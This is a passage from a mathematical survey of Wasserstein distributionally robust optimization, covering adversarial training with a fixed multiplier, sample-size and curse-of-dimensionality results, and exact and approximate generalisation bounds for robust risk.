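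The error can also be large. Suppose we replace the jump in the brittle model's loss with a steep ramp that rises from 0 at 0.99 to 100 at 1. The loss is now Lipschitz and its gradient is zero at every training point, so the formula gives a robust risk of 0, but the adversary of order 2 with $\varepsilon=0.02$ still achieves 4. The formula also gives 0 for the hinge classifier with margins of 11, whose robust risk at order 2 is 0.004. For this classifier at order 1, the error is 0.4 and proportional to $\varepsilon$, which is why the theorem excludes that order. *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (Sauldubois, 2026) gives an explicit second-order term, which improves the approximation for smooth losses and small radii. A guarantee would still need a bound on the remainder of the expansion.

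### Training with a fixed multiplier

Sinha and colleagues keep the dual formula but fix $\lambda$ in advance, which gives up control of the budget. They train the model to minimise the average penalised loss. At each training step, the algorithm draws an example $z_i$ and runs gradient ascent from it to find a $z'$ that nearly maximises $f(z')-\lambda c(z',z_i)$, where $c$ is the transport cost. It then updates the model's parameters with the gradient of the ordinary loss at $z'$. When the maximiser is unique, this is the correct gradient of the penalised loss, because a small shift of the maximiser has no first-order effect on the maximum.

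Fixing the penalty weight $\lambda$ makes the inner search tractable for smooth losses. Suppose the loss has smoothness constant $L$, meaning that its gradient with respect to the input changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The loss can then curve upwards by at most $L$ in any direction. If the transport cost is $\tfrac12\|x'-x\|_2^2$, subtracting the penalty adds downward curvature of $\lambda$ in every direction. When $\lambda>L$, the loss minus the penalty is therefore strongly concave, so it has a single peak, which gradient ascent approaches at a geometric rate. (If the cost is the full squared distance, $\lambda>L/2$ is enough.) The outer training loop then converges to a stationary point at the same rate as ordinary stochastic gradient descent, apart from a fixed error that depends on how accurately the algorithm solves the inner problem. Sinha and colleagues report that training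 takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, similar to other forms of adversarial training.

The budget is known only once the maximisers have been found. It is the average cost, $\hat\rho$, of moving the training examples to their maximisers. By duality, the average loss on the altered examples is exactly the robust risk for budget $\hat\rho$. In the regression example above, a multiplier of 36 corresponds to a radius of 0.1 and a multiplier of 20 to a radius of 0.5, while at 16 or below the penalised loss is infinite. The correspondence depends on the weights, so the implied budget changes as the model trains. For any other budget $\rho$, the average penalised loss plus $\lambda\rho$ is still an upper bound on the empirical robust risk. Sinha and colleagues use this bound to derive their statistical certificate for new data.

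However, the upper bound requires the true maximum. If gradient ascent stops at a lower peak, the computed penalised loss is too small, and adding $\lambda\rho$ may give a number below the robust risk. Strong concavity rules out false peaks and limits the error from stopping early, but it requires a large $\lambda$, which corresponds to a small $\rho$. The argument also does not cover the squared largest-coordinate norm, because that norm does not curve in every direction. Sinha and colleagues offer only a heuristic for that case.

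The guarantee does not cover networks with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output $\max\{0,s\}$ for an input $s$. Their slope jumps at the kinks, so in general they have no finite smoothness constant, and no multiplier is large enough to make the inner problem concave. Sinha and colleagues also adapt an argument of Katz and colleagues to show, by reduction from the logic problem 3-SAT, that finding the worst input within a box is NP-hard for ReLU networks in general. No polynomial-time method can therefore work for every such network unless P equals NP. This result concerns the worst choice of weights, and a particular trained network may be easier. Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth activations such as exponential linear units, which replace the kink with a curve.

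Even with smooth activations, the condition can fail on real data. Sinha and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with exponential linear units on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. At their main setting of the multiplier, the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. When they halved the multiplier to train against a stronger adversary, it was not strongly concave for more than 10% of the images. The method matched or beat other forms of adversarial training against small attacks but did worse against large ones, especially attacks constrained by the largest change to any coordinate.

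## How large the ball must be for the training loss to bound the true risk

Duality makes it possible to compute, or at least bound, the empirical robust risk during training. Whether this risk also bounds the loss on new data depends on the size of the ball. A ball that contains the true distribution $P$ works for every loss function, but in high dimension it must be very large. A much smaller ball is enough if it only has to raise the loss of each model in a limited class by more than that model's sampling error.

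### Covering the true distribution

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, take the first route. Suppose that $W_p(\hat P_n,P)\le\varepsilon$. Then $P$ is one of the distributions that the adversary may choose, and therefore

$$R(P,f)\;\le\;\sup_{Q:\,W_p(\hat P_n,Q)\le\varepsilon}R(Q,f)\;=\;R_{\varepsilon,p}(\hat P_n,f).$$

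The argument holds for every model $f$ at once, including one chosen by training on the data, and uses no measure of the function class's complexity. The clean-risk bound can fail only if the ball misses $P$, so if the ball contains $P$ with probability $1-\delta$, the bound holds with at least that probability. A larger radius also covers distribution shifts. If the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the sample contains $P$, then by the triangle inequality the ball of radius $\varepsilon+\eta$ contains every distribution within $\eta$ of $P$.

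The radius comes from a concentration theorem of Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*. For data in $d\neq2$ dimensions whose tails decay fast enough (bounded data always qualify), Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn state it for $W_1$ and $\varepsilon\le1$ as

$$\Pr\big\{W_1(P,\hat P_n)\ge\varepsilon\big\}\le c_1\exp\big(-c_2\,n\,\varepsilon^{\max\{d,2\}}\big),$$

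where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the dimension and the tails. Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon_n=\left(\frac{\log(c_1/\delta)}{c_2\,n}\right)^{1/\max\{d,2\}}.$$

*Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) uses a trained predictor instead of a formula to set the radius from features of the dataset, and the same proof still holds. But the predicted radius must still exceed the actual distance from $P$ to the centre of the ball with probability $1-\delta$, and learning the radius does not reduce that distance.

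If labels are fixed, a ball of any finite radius around $\hat P_n$ will usually fail to contain $P$. When 10,000 examples come from two equally common classes, the probability that the sample contains exactly 5,000 of each is below 1%. With any other split, every transport plan from $\hat P_n$ to $P$ must relabel some mass, at infinite cost. A different proof would not help, because the bound itself can fail. A classifier that always predicts the first class has an error rate equal to the frequency of the second class. Moving inputs does not change that rate, so the classifier's empirical robust error rate falls below its true error rate about half the time. An exact bound for a hypothesis class that contains this classifier therefore needs a finite cost $\kappa$ for flipping a label, which the bounds in this section assume. At $n=10{,}000$, the typical imbalance is 0.4 percentage points,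 which adds only about $0.004\,\kappa$ to the transport cost.

### The curse of dimensionality

Fournier and Guillin show that, for data with enough finite moments, the expected transport cost of order $p$ between the sample and $P$ is at most of order $n^{-1/2}$ when $p>d/2$ and $n^{-p/d}$ when $p<d/2$. Taking the $p$-th root to convert the cost to a distance gives a rate of $n^{-1/d}$ in the second case.

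Their proof compares the two distributions at every scale. Cut a cube into $2^{d\ell}$ cells with sides proportional to $2^{-\ell}$. A cell of probability $q$ has a sampling error of about $\sqrt{q/n}$, and over all cells these errors add up to at most $\sqrt{2^{d\ell}/n}$. Correcting them means moving mass over distances of about $2^{-\ell}$, so level $\ell$ contributes a cost of about

$$2^{-p\ell}\sqrt{2^{d\ell}/n}=2^{(d/2-p)\ell}/\sqrt n.$$

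When $p>d/2$, the coarsest level dominates, and the total is of order $n^{-1/2}$. When $p<d/2$, the contributions grow as the cells shrink, until there are as many cells as examples, at $2^{d\ell}=n$. Beyond that level the contributions fall, because the errors already involve most of the mass and cannot grow further. The peak contribution is therefore of order $2^{-p\ell}=n^{-p/d}$.

For the uniform distribution on a cube, no rate better than $n^{-1/d}$ is possible when $d>2p$. If we divide the cube into $n$ cells, a constant fraction of them is still empty after $n$ random draws, and much of the mass in those empty cells lies at a distance of order $n^{-1/d}$ from the nearest example.

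MNIST has $n=60{,}000$ training images of $d=784$ pixels each, so $n^{-1/d}$ is about 0.986, which is only 1.4% smaller than its value for a single image. Halving this factor would take $2^{784} \approx 10^{236}$ times as much data.

The rate omits the constant, but the distance can be estimated directly for uniform data on the unit cube. In 784 dimensions, the average Euclidean distance from a new point to the nearest of 60,000 training points is about 10.5, by a normal approximation. Any transport plan must move mass at least this far on average, so $W_1(P,\hat P_n)$ is at least about 10.5. Two random points in the cube are on average 11.4 apart. A ball large enough to contain $P$ therefore gives the adversary nearly enough budget to replace every image with an unrelated one.

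Real images are far from uniform, and Fournier and Guillin note that convergence can be much faster for irregular distributions. Suppose the images came from applying a Lipschitz map to uniform points in a ten-dimensional cube. The rate would then be $n^{-1/10}$, because the map stretches distances by at most a constant factor. At $n=60{,}000$, $n^{-1/10}$ is 0.33, and halving it would take 1,024 times the data. That is far less than $2^{784}$ times, but far more than the 4 times that an $n^{-1/2}$ rate requires.

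Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn themselves advise against using $\varepsilon_n$ in practice and recommend choosing the radius by cross-validation or the bootstrap. They consider the formula too cautious because its constants are loose, it ignores the training data, and the robust risk may be a valid upper bound even when the ball does not contain $P$. The later theory developed from the third reason.

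### Why the ball can miss the true distribution

A classical identity of Kantorovich and Rubinstein shows what coverage demands in terms of losses:

$$W_1(P,\hat P_n)=\sup\big\{R(P,f)-R(\hat P_n,f):\ f\text{ has slope at most }1\big\}.$$

A $W_1$ ball around the training sample therefore contains $P$ exactly when its radius is at least the sampling error of every function with slope at most 1. One such function is the distance to the nearest training point, which averages 0 on the sample and, in the cube example, about 10.5 on new data. This function in effect encodes the whole training set. Few practical model classes contain anything like it, and a guarantee for a class that excludes such functions does not have to account for them.

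For the linear losses $f(x)=\theta^\top x$ on the same cube, with an adversary that can move points anywhere in space, the robust risk is the empirical risk plus $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_2$ for every order $p$. The sampling error is $\theta^\top(\mu-\hat\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the true mean and $\hat\mu$ the sample mean, and it is at most $\|\theta\|_2\,\|\mu-\hat\mu\|_2$. The exact bound therefore holds for all $\theta$ at once whenever $\varepsilon\ge\|\mu-\hat\mu\|_2$. At $n=60{,}000$ this distance is about $\sqrt{784/(12\times60{,}000)}=0.033$, about 300 times smaller than the radius needed for coverage, and it falls as $n^{-1/2}$.

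Here the ball contains no distribution resembling $P$, but for every loss in the class, the worst-case risk over the ball exceeds the average training loss by at least that loss's sampling error. Comparing this increase with the sampling error is easy for linear models because their robust risk has a closed form. For general losses, the comparison requires the dual formula.

### The exact bound of Le and Malick

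Le and Malick assume that the sample space is compact and that the transport cost $c(z,z')$ is continuous and vanishes only when $z=z'$. The losses must be continuous, and the class $\mathcal F$ must be compact in the supremum norm, with a finite entropy integral $\mathfrak C(\mathcal F)$. They define the integral with packing numbers, which changes it by at most a factor of two. These conditions hold for any model on bounded data whose parameters range over a closed, bounded set and whose loss is Lipschitz in the parameters and the data jointly. The loss need not be differentiable, so the theorem covers the hinge loss and ReLU networks.

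A further condition keeps the robust problem from becoming trivial. The critical radius is

$$\rho_{\rm crit}=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \mathbb E_{z\sim P}\Big[\min\big\{c(z,z'):\ z'\text{ maximises }f\big\}\Big].$$

The critical radius $\rho_{\rm crit}$ is a transport budget rather than a distance. For each model, take the average cost of moving every example to the nearest worst point, meaning a point where that model's loss is largest. The critical radius is the lowest such average over the models in the class. With a larger budget, the adversary can put all the mass of $P$ on worst points of some model, whose population robust risk is then its largest loss. For the brittle model of the first section, moving data from $[0,1]$ to the point 1 has an average cost of $1/3$ in squared distance. The cautious model has the same loss everywhere, so every point is a worst point, and the critical radius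 of any class containing this model is zero. The theorem requires $\rho_{\rm crit}>0$, which excludes such a class. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the exact bound holds trivially for a constant loss.

Write $V_n(\rho,f)$ and $V(\rho,f)$ for the empirical and population robust risks at transport budget $\rho$, and $M$ for the largest absolute value of any loss in the class. The theorem provides a constant $\lambda_{\rm low}>0$ such that, if

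$$\rho>\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad n>\frac{16(\alpha+\beta)^2}{\rho_{\rm crit}^2},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every $f\in\mathcal F$ satisfies $R(P,f)\le V_n(\rho,f)$. The two other constants are

$$\alpha=48\Big(M+\frac1{\lambda_{\rm low}}\Big)\Big(\mathfrak C(\mathcal F)+\frac2{\lambda_{\rm low}}\Big)+\frac{2M}{\lambda_{\rm low}}\sqrt{2\log\frac2\delta},$$

$$\beta=\frac{96\,\mathfrak C(\mathcal F)}{\lambda_{\rm low}}+\frac{4M}{\lambda_{\rm low}}\sqrt{2\log\frac4\delta}.$$

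The proof first bounds the multiplier $\lambda$, the adversary's penalty per unit of transport, away from zero. As $\lambda$ falls towards zero, the adversary's best moves approach the points where $f$ is largest, and the average transport cost approaches a value of at least $\rho_{\rm crit}$. Le and Malick use the compactness of the class to show that this happens uniformly over models, with an average transport cost of at least $\rho_{\rm crit}/4$ for every model whenever $\lambda \le 2\lambda_{\rm low}$. If the allowed transport cost is smaller than $\rho_{\rm crit}/4$, such a $\lambda$ is too small to enforce the limit, so the optimal multiplier for $P$ must be at least $2\lambda_{\rm low}$. The argument is by contradiction, so it shows that $\lambda_{\rm low}$ exists without giving a formula for it.

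The same must hold on the sample. The dual objective is convex in $\lambda$, so its minimum lies above $\lambda_{\rm low}$ whenever the objective is lower at $2\lambda_{\rm low}$ than at $\lambda_{\rm low}$. Under $P$, the average penalised loss falls over this interval by at least $\rho_{\rm crit}/4$ per unit of $\lambda$. Uniform convergence at the two endpoints implies that, with probability at least $1-\delta/2$, the rate on the sample is smaller by at most $\beta/\sqrt n$. A budget of at most $\rho_{\rm crit}/4-\beta/\sqrt n$ is therefore small enough to keep the minimum above $\lambda_{\rm low}$.

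Next the proof converts sampling error into transport budget. Divide the penalised loss by the multiplier:

$$\frac{\varphi_\lambda(z)}{\lambda}=\sup_{z'}\Big\{\frac{f(z')}{\lambda}-c(z,z')\Big\}.$$

For $\lambda\ge\lambda_{\rm low}$ this quantity is at most $M/\lambda_{\rm low}$ in size, and it changes by at most $M+1/\lambda_{\rm low}$ times any change in $f$ and $1/\lambda$. Uniform convergence therefore applies to all models and all such multipliers at once. With probability at least $1-\delta/2$,

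$$\mathbb E_P[\varphi_\lambda(z)]-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varphi_\lambda(z_i)\;\le\;\lambda\,\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n}.$$

The error is proportional to $\lambda$, and so is the budget term $\lambda\rho$ in the dual formula. The two combine to give

$$\lambda\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varphi_\lambda(z_i)\;\ge\;\lambda\Big(\rho-\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n}\Big)+\mathbb E_P[\varphi_\lambda(z)].$$

Minimising both sides over $\lambda$ produces the result:

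$$V_n(\rho,f)\;\ge\;V\Big(\rho-\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n},\,f\Big)\;\ge\;R(P,f).$$

An ordinary generalisation bound adds a term for sampling error to the training loss. Here part of the adversary's budget covers that error, so the bound needs no extra term. The condition on $n$ ensures that some budget lies between $\alpha/\sqrt n$ and $\rho_{\rm crit}/4-\beta/\sqrt n$. The clean-risk bound also holds for larger budgets, because $V_n$ never decreases as $\rho$ grows. The first inequality is stronger than the clean-risk bound. With a training budget of $2\alpha/\sqrt n$, for example, the training loss also bounds the risk under any test distribution within $\alpha/\sqrt n$ of $P$.

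Le and Malick also bound how far the training loss can exceed the true risk. For moderate budgets, $V_n(\rho,f)\le V(\rho+\alpha/\sqrt n,f)$ with high probability. If the cost is $d(z,z')^p$ and every loss has slope at most $L$, the training loss then exceeds the true risk by at most $L(\rho+\alpha/\sqrt n)^{1/p}$.

### The size of the constants

Suppose the losses are bounded by $M=1$, and take $\lambda_{\rm low}=1$, an entropy integral of 10 and $\delta=0.05$. Then

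$$\alpha=48\times2\times12+2\sqrt{2\log40}\approx1{,}157,\qquad\beta=960+4\sqrt{2\log80}\approx972,$$

and the theorem requires

$$n>\frac{7.25\times10^7}{\rho_{\rm crit}^2}.$$

If the transport cost between any two points in the sample space is at most 1, then $\rho_{\rm crit}$ is at most 1 and the theorem requires at least 72 million examples. With $\rho_{\rm crit}=0.1$ it requires 7 billion. At $n=60{,}000$, the smallest budget the theorem allows, $\alpha/\sqrt n$, would be 4.7, which is more than enough to move every example to any point in the space. The robust risk would then equal the largest possible loss, which is trivially an upper bound on the true risk.

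More favourable values of $\lambda_{\rm low}$ and $\rho_{\rm crit}$ do not help much, because the two constrain each other. If the losses lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty per unit of transport cost is $2\lambda_{\rm low}$, no worthwhile move has a transport cost above $1/(2\lambda_{\rm low})$. By the definition of $\lambda_{\rm low}$, the adversary still incurs a transport cost of at least $\rho_{\rm crit}/4$ at this penalty, so $\rho_{\rm crit}\le2/\lambda_{\rm low}$. Under this constraint, with the same entropy integral and confidence, the required sample size never falls below about 16 million, or 13 million if the losses are first shifted to lie between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$. For large classes, the required sample size grows with the square of the entropy integral, so it is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. For an entropy integral of 1,000, it is about $6\times10^{11}/\rho_{\rm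 crit}^2$.

Even above the threshold, the guarantee can be loose. With 100 million examples, $\rho_{\rm crit}=1$, squared-distance cost and the smallest admissible budget, the training loss may exceed the true risk by up to 0.48 times the largest slope of the loss. Le and Malick acknowledge that the constants could be improved. They estimate $\lambda_{\rm low}$ for linear models and suggest that a theory restricted to the few solutions an optimiser reaches could give better results.

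### Budgets, distances and flat losses

Le and Malick state their $1/\sqrt n$ rate in units of transport cost. If the cost is squared distance, the smallest admissible radius, measured as a distance, is $\sqrt\alpha\,n^{-1/4}$, or $34\,n^{-1/4}$ with the constants above. If the cost is the distance itself, this radius falls as $n^{-1/2}$.

The slower rate for squared cost is unavoidable at this level of generality. Let half the data sit at 0 and half at 1, with $[0,1]$ as the sample space. Let the loss be 0 up to 0.4, rise in a straight line to 1 at 0.6, and stay at 1 from there on. The true risk is 0.5, and the empirical risk is the fraction of the sample at 1. With 95% confidence this fraction is at most about $0.82/\sqrt n$ too low. Small movements achieve nothing, because the loss is flat around both clusters. To make up the shortfall, the adversary has to carry mass from 0 to 0.6 at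 a squared cost of 0.36 per unit. The exact bound therefore needs

$$\rho\ge0.36\times\frac{0.82}{\sqrt n}\approx\frac{0.30}{\sqrt n},$$

which is a distance of about $0.54\,n^{-1/4}$. So the theorem has the right rate for this loss. Its constant is another matter: for a class consisting of this one function the entropy integral is zero, $\lambda_{\rm low}$ is about 1.39, and the formula gives $\alpha\approx123$, about 400 times the value actually needed.

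The ball can be much smaller when the loss has a nonzero gradient where the data lie. For small $\varepsilon$ and order 2, the robust risk rises by about $\varepsilon G$, where $G$ is the root mean square of the gradient norm. Its slope in the budget $\varepsilon^2$ is therefore about $G/(2\varepsilon)$. This slope is the multiplier, and it grows as the ball shrinks, whereas Le and Malick's argument uses only the fixed lower bound $\lambda_{\rm low}$. Offsetting a sampling error of $s/\sqrt n$ in the loss then takes only $2\varepsilon s/(G\sqrt n)$ of the budget. The total budget $\varepsilon^2$ is enough once $\varepsilon\ge2s/(G\sqrt n)$, so the radius can be of order $n^{-1/2}$.

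Azizian and colleagues prove exact bounds at this faster rate and cite asymptotic results by Blanchet and colleagues according to which the rate is optimal. In their units, a radius $\rho$ covers every distribution whose squared distance from $P$ is at most $\rho(\rho-\rho_n)$, with $\rho_n$ of order $n^{-1/2}$. A radius of $2\rho_n$ therefore protects against shifts of up to 71% of that radius. The radius can be at most about half of a critical radius. This critical radius is defined as in Le and Malick's theorem, except that the transport cost is half the squared distance and the final result is square-rooted.

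The faster rate requires stronger assumptions. The sample space must be convex as well as compact, and the cost must be Euclidean. The losses must be twice differentiable with bounded, Lipschitz derivatives, which rules out the hinge loss and ReLU networks. The mean squared gradient must stay above a positive constant across the whole class, which excludes the flat loss of the two-cluster example. Every loss must also fall away from its maximisers in a regular manner. In a second theorem, Azizian and colleagues drop this last condition, but the radius must then stay below a positive constant for which they give no formula. The gradient condition conflicts most with practice, since a classifier that separates its data by wide margins has a gradient close to zero at most examples.

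### Approximate bounds from transport inequalities

Before these exact results, Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, had obtained a distance of order $n^{-1/2}$ by allowing a small error term. His main assumption concerns the data. A distribution $P$ satisfies the transport inequality $T_p(\tau)$ if

$$W_p(Q,P)\le\sqrt{\tau\,H(Q\|P)}\qquad\text{for every }Q,$$

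where $H$ is the relative entropy, another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The inequality means that moving $P$ a long way always produces a distribution that is easy to tell apart from $P$.

For a single loss, a standard large-deviation bound shows that the probability that the empirical risk falls short of the true risk by $e$ or more is at most $\exp(-nh)$, where $h$ is the smallest relative entropy of any distribution $Q$ whose expected loss is at least $e$ below that of $P$. Let $r$ be the smallest radius at which an adversary trying to *lower* the loss can reduce the expected loss by $e$. Every such $Q$ lies at distance at least $r$ from $P$, so the transport inequality gives $h\ge r^2/\tau$. Setting $\exp(-nr^2/\tau)=e^{-t}$ yields $r=\sqrt{\tau t/n}$. With probability at least $1-e^{-t}$, the shortfall is at most the reduction this adversary can achieve within that radius.

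Two substitutions remain, because robust training uses an adversary who raises the loss and a ball centred on the sample. For $W_1$ they cost nothing if the sample space is unbounded and each loss keeps its largest slope out to infinity, as the hinge loss does. An adversary who raises the loss then adds exactly $\varepsilon$ times the largest slope to the risk, whatever the centre of the ball, and one who lowers it can take away at most that much. For $W_2$, Gao assumes smooth losses and replaces the change in risk with $\varepsilon$ times the gradient norm, which introduces errors of order $\varepsilon^2$. To cover a parametric class, he takes a cover of the parameter set $\Theta$ at scale $1/n$ and uses

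$$\varepsilon_n=\sqrt{\frac{\tau\,\big(t+\log\mathcal N(\Theta,1/n)\big)}{n}}$$

for $W_1$, and a slightly larger radius for $W_2$. With $k$ parameters the radius is of order $\sqrt{k/n}$ up to logarithms, and the remainder is of order $1/n$ for $W_1$ and $k/n$ for $W_2$.

Suppose the data lie in a set of diameter 1, which gives $T_1(2)$, and 100 parameters range over another set of diameter 1. Suppose also that the loss changes by no more than the parameters do. At $n=60{,}000$ and $t=3$, the radius is 0.20 and the remainder is 0.00005, with 95% confidence. These numbers are far more practical than the radius of 4.7 that the exact theorem required for a class of similar complexity, also with distance as the cost.

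A slightly larger radius can absorb the error term and make the bound exact. If every loss in the class has a largest slope of at least 0.1, increasing the radius by 0.0005 raises each robust risk by at least 0.00005, which is enough to cover the error term. The same method works for $W_2$ with smooth losses when the gradient norms stay above a positive constant, since an extra radius of order $1/n$ is then enough for a fixed class. It fails for flat losses, because a small increase in the radius barely changes their robust risk.

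The covering argument makes the radius depend on the number of parameters. Gao's second approach uses a localised Rademacher complexity, which measures only the members of the class whose slope is below a given level. The ball adds little to a loss with a small slope, but such a loss also has a small sampling error, so one radius can work for both steep and flat losses. In some of his examples, the resulting radius does not depend on the dimension.

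The transport inequality is much more restrictive at order 2 than at order 1. Every bounded distribution and every distribution with Gaussian-like tails satisfies $T_1$ for some $\tau$. The inequality $T_2$ holds for Gaussians and other distributions with strongly log-concave densities, but it fails for the two clusters at 0 and 1. Shifting a mass $s$ between them gives a $W_2^2$ of $s$ but a relative entropy of only about $2s^2$, so no constant $\tau$ is large enough for all small $s$. Data whose classes are completely separated also violate $T_2$.

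An and Gao extend the approach to Wasserstein orders between 1 and 2 and to losses with kinks. They also impose the transport inequality on the whole sample instead of requiring independent examples, which allows data from some Markov chains. The loss now needs to be smooth only between the kinks, but the remainder gains a term for the probability mass close to a kink, typically of order $1/n$ when the radius is of order $n^{-1/2}$. For $W_1$ they no longer need the largest slope to persist to infinity, but the remainder then depends on how many examples can reach slopes close to the largest one. If the distribution of these slopes has a positive density at its upper end, the remainder is of order $n^{-2/3}$, which is about 0.002 at $n=10{,}000$, ignoring constants.

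For orders $p$ above 1, An and Gao also need a lower bound $\eta$ on the average slope of each loss, as Azizian and colleagues do, and their constants get worse as the order approaches 1. The width of the region around a kink that counts towards the remainder is the radius times $(pL/\eta)^{1/(p-1)}$, where $L$ is the largest slope. With $L/\eta=2$, this factor is 4 at order 2 and $2.2^{10}$, or about 2,700, at order 1.1.

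Since several of these remainders grow with the radius, the approximate bounds are most useful when the radius shrinks as the sample grows. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, observe that most guarantees in the field share this feature, so the ball protects against overfitting rather than changes in the data. They cite the theorem of Azizian and colleagues as an exception. The paper's own bound concerns one fixed shifted distribution. One of its terms falls as the ball approaches that distribution and another rises with the radius, so a larger ball can improve the guarantee up to a point.

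### What entropic regularisation does to exactness

Some algorithms make the inner maximisation easier by penalising the adversary for choosing perturbations too precisely. They fix a reference plan that adds random noise, usually Gaussian, to each example, and subtract from the adversary's objective $s$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from that plan, where $s$ sets the penalty's strength. This replaces the supremum in the penalised loss with a smooth average over noisy copies of the example, giving exponentially more weight to copies with high loss and low transport cost.

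This smoothing simplifies the theory in one respect. Azizian and colleagues no longer need their conditions on gradients and maximisers, provided that the noise level and $s$ shrink in proportion to the radius. But the guarantee loses its original target. The empirical regularised robust risk is an upper bound on the average loss on *noisy* data,

$$\mathbb E_{z\sim P}\,\mathbb E_{z'\sim\text{noise around }z}\,[f(z')],$$

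and not on $R(P,f)$. The cause is that the adversary can no longer leave the data alone for free. A plan that moves nothing puts all the mass of an example on a single point, and its divergence from a continuous noise distribution is infinite.

Le and Malick allow a second entropy term in the budget constraint and reach a similar conclusion. Their regularised risk bounds the loss minus an entropy term under any distribution that is close to $P$ in the regularised transport cost, but $P$ itself may not be close to $P$ in this sense. The budget must also exceed the average cost of the noise. In 784 dimensions, Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 per pixel has a mean squared length of 7.84, so the radius would have to exceed 2.8. Regularisation gives an explicit value for $\lambda_{\rm low}$, but one of order $e^{-M/s}$, which is about $5\times10^{-5}$ for $M=1$ and $s=0.1$. Since $\alpha$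 contains the square of $1/\lambda_{\rm low}$, $\alpha$ would be of order $10^{10}$.

Whether a bound on the noisy risk also covers the true risk depends on the model. If the loss is convex in the inputs, as for a linear classifier with hinge loss, zero-mean noise cannot lower the average loss, so the bound covers both, although cutting off the noise at the edge of the sample space can disturb this slightly. For a network, noise can raise or lower the average loss. If the slope of the loss in the inputs is at most $L$, noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ per coordinate changes the risk by at most $L\sigma\sqrt d$, which is 0.028 for $L=1$, $\sigma=0.001$ and 784 pixels. Adding this amount to the regularised training loss restores an upper bound on the true risk.

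## Bounds on risk under attack at test time

When the test distribution is under attack, the bound must apply to the population robust risk $R_{\varepsilon,p}(P,f)$. If training uses the attacker's radius, the Wasserstein ball has no room left to cover sampling error. The exact bounds allow training at a somewhat larger radius to make up for this, but most theorems for this setting keep the attacker's radius and add an error term. This term also covers chance imbalances between the classes, so labels can stay fixed.

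### Covering the penalised losses

Write $\varphi_{\lambda,f}$ for the penalised loss of a model $f$. By duality, every $\lambda\ge0$ gives

$$R_{\varepsilon,p}(P,f)\le\lambda\rho+\mathbb E_{z\sim P}[\varphi_{\lambda,f}(z)].$$

Replacing this expectation with the training average requires uniform convergence, which depends on the size of the class of penalised losses.

That class turns out to be no larger than the original one. Suppose two losses $f$ and $g$ differ by at most $u$ at every point. Then for any example $z$ and any altered example $z'$,

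$$f(z')-\lambda\,d(z,z')^p\;\le\;g(z')-\lambda\,d(z,z')^p+u\;\le\;\varphi_{\lambda,g}(z)+u.$$

Taking the supremum over $z'$ on the left gives $\varphi_{\lambda,f}(z)\le\varphi_{\lambda,g}(z)+u$, and the same argument works with $f$ and $g$ exchanged. Therefore

$$\|\varphi_{\lambda,f}-\varphi_{\lambda,g}\|_\infty\le\|f-g\|_\infty.$$

The transport cost cancels when the penalised losses of two models are compared at the same perturbation, because it does not depend on the model. If a finite set of losses covers $\mathcal F$ to within $u$, their penalised versions cover the penalised class to within $u$. The covering numbers and the entropy integral of the penalised class are therefore at most those of $\mathcal F$, for any value of the multiplier.

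The rest is ordinary learning theory. If the losses lie between 0 and $M$, so do the penalised losses, and replacing one training example changes the largest gap between expectation and average by at most $M/n$. McDiarmid's inequality, which applies to any quantity that no single example can change much, shows that this gap exceeds its mean by more than $Mt/\sqrt n$ with probability at most $e^{-2t^2}$. The mean is at most twice the expected Rademacher complexity of the penalised class, and the entropy integral bounds that complexity by $12\,\mathfrak C(\mathcal F)/\sqrt n$. So for a fixed $\lambda$, with probability at least $1-e^{-2t^2}$, every $f\in\mathcal F$ satisfies

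$$R_{\varepsilon,p}(P,f)\le\lambda\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varphi_{\lambda,f}(z_i)+\frac{24\,\mathfrak C(\mathcal F)}{\sqrt n}+\frac{Mt}{\sqrt n}.$$

Lee and Raginsky prove this inequality as a step towards their main theorem. With $M=1$, an entropy integral of 10 and $n=60{,}000$, the complexity term is 0.98, so the bound is nearly vacuous. Reducing the term to 0.1 requires 5.8 million examples.

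### Models that differ only off the data

The Rademacher complexity of the original losses cannot replace the entropy integral here, because it depends only on the losses' values at the sample points. In Lee and Raginsky's example of the cautious and brittle models, this complexity does not change as the brittle model's loss $\alpha$ grows. Yet with $\alpha=100$, $\varepsilon=0.02$, order 2 and ten training points, robust training picks the brittle model with probability $(1-0.02\times10)^{10}\approx0.11$, and the excess risk is then 9.6.

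$\alpha$ also sets the range of the losses, which appears in the bound separately, so this variant keeps the losses between 0 and 1. The data are uniformly distributed on a segment of length 1 in the plane. Each model has a set $A$, a finite union of intervals on the segment. Its loss is 1 at points exactly 0.001 above $A$ and 0 everywhere else. Every model therefore has loss 0 on all data, so the class has Rademacher complexity 0 and ordinary generalisation is perfect.

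Suppose we draw ten training points and pick the model whose set $A$ excludes every point within 0.01 of them. At least 80% of the data lie directly below a point with loss 1. An adversary of order 2 with $\varepsilon=0.001$ can lift all of that mass, so the population robust risk is at least 0.8. But the nearest input with loss 1 is about 0.01 away from a training point. The same budget can move only 1% of the sample's mass that far, so the empirical robust risk is 0.01.

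Any two of these models differ by 1 in the uniform norm. Since the class is infinite, its entropy integral is infinite and the covering bound is vacuous, as it should be. The Rademacher complexity of the *penalised* losses would also be large enough, but bounding it requires knowing how the models behave away from the data. A cover in the uniform norm controls this behaviour crudely, because it requires closeness everywhere, including at inputs that no adversary could reach.

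### Choosing the multiplier after training

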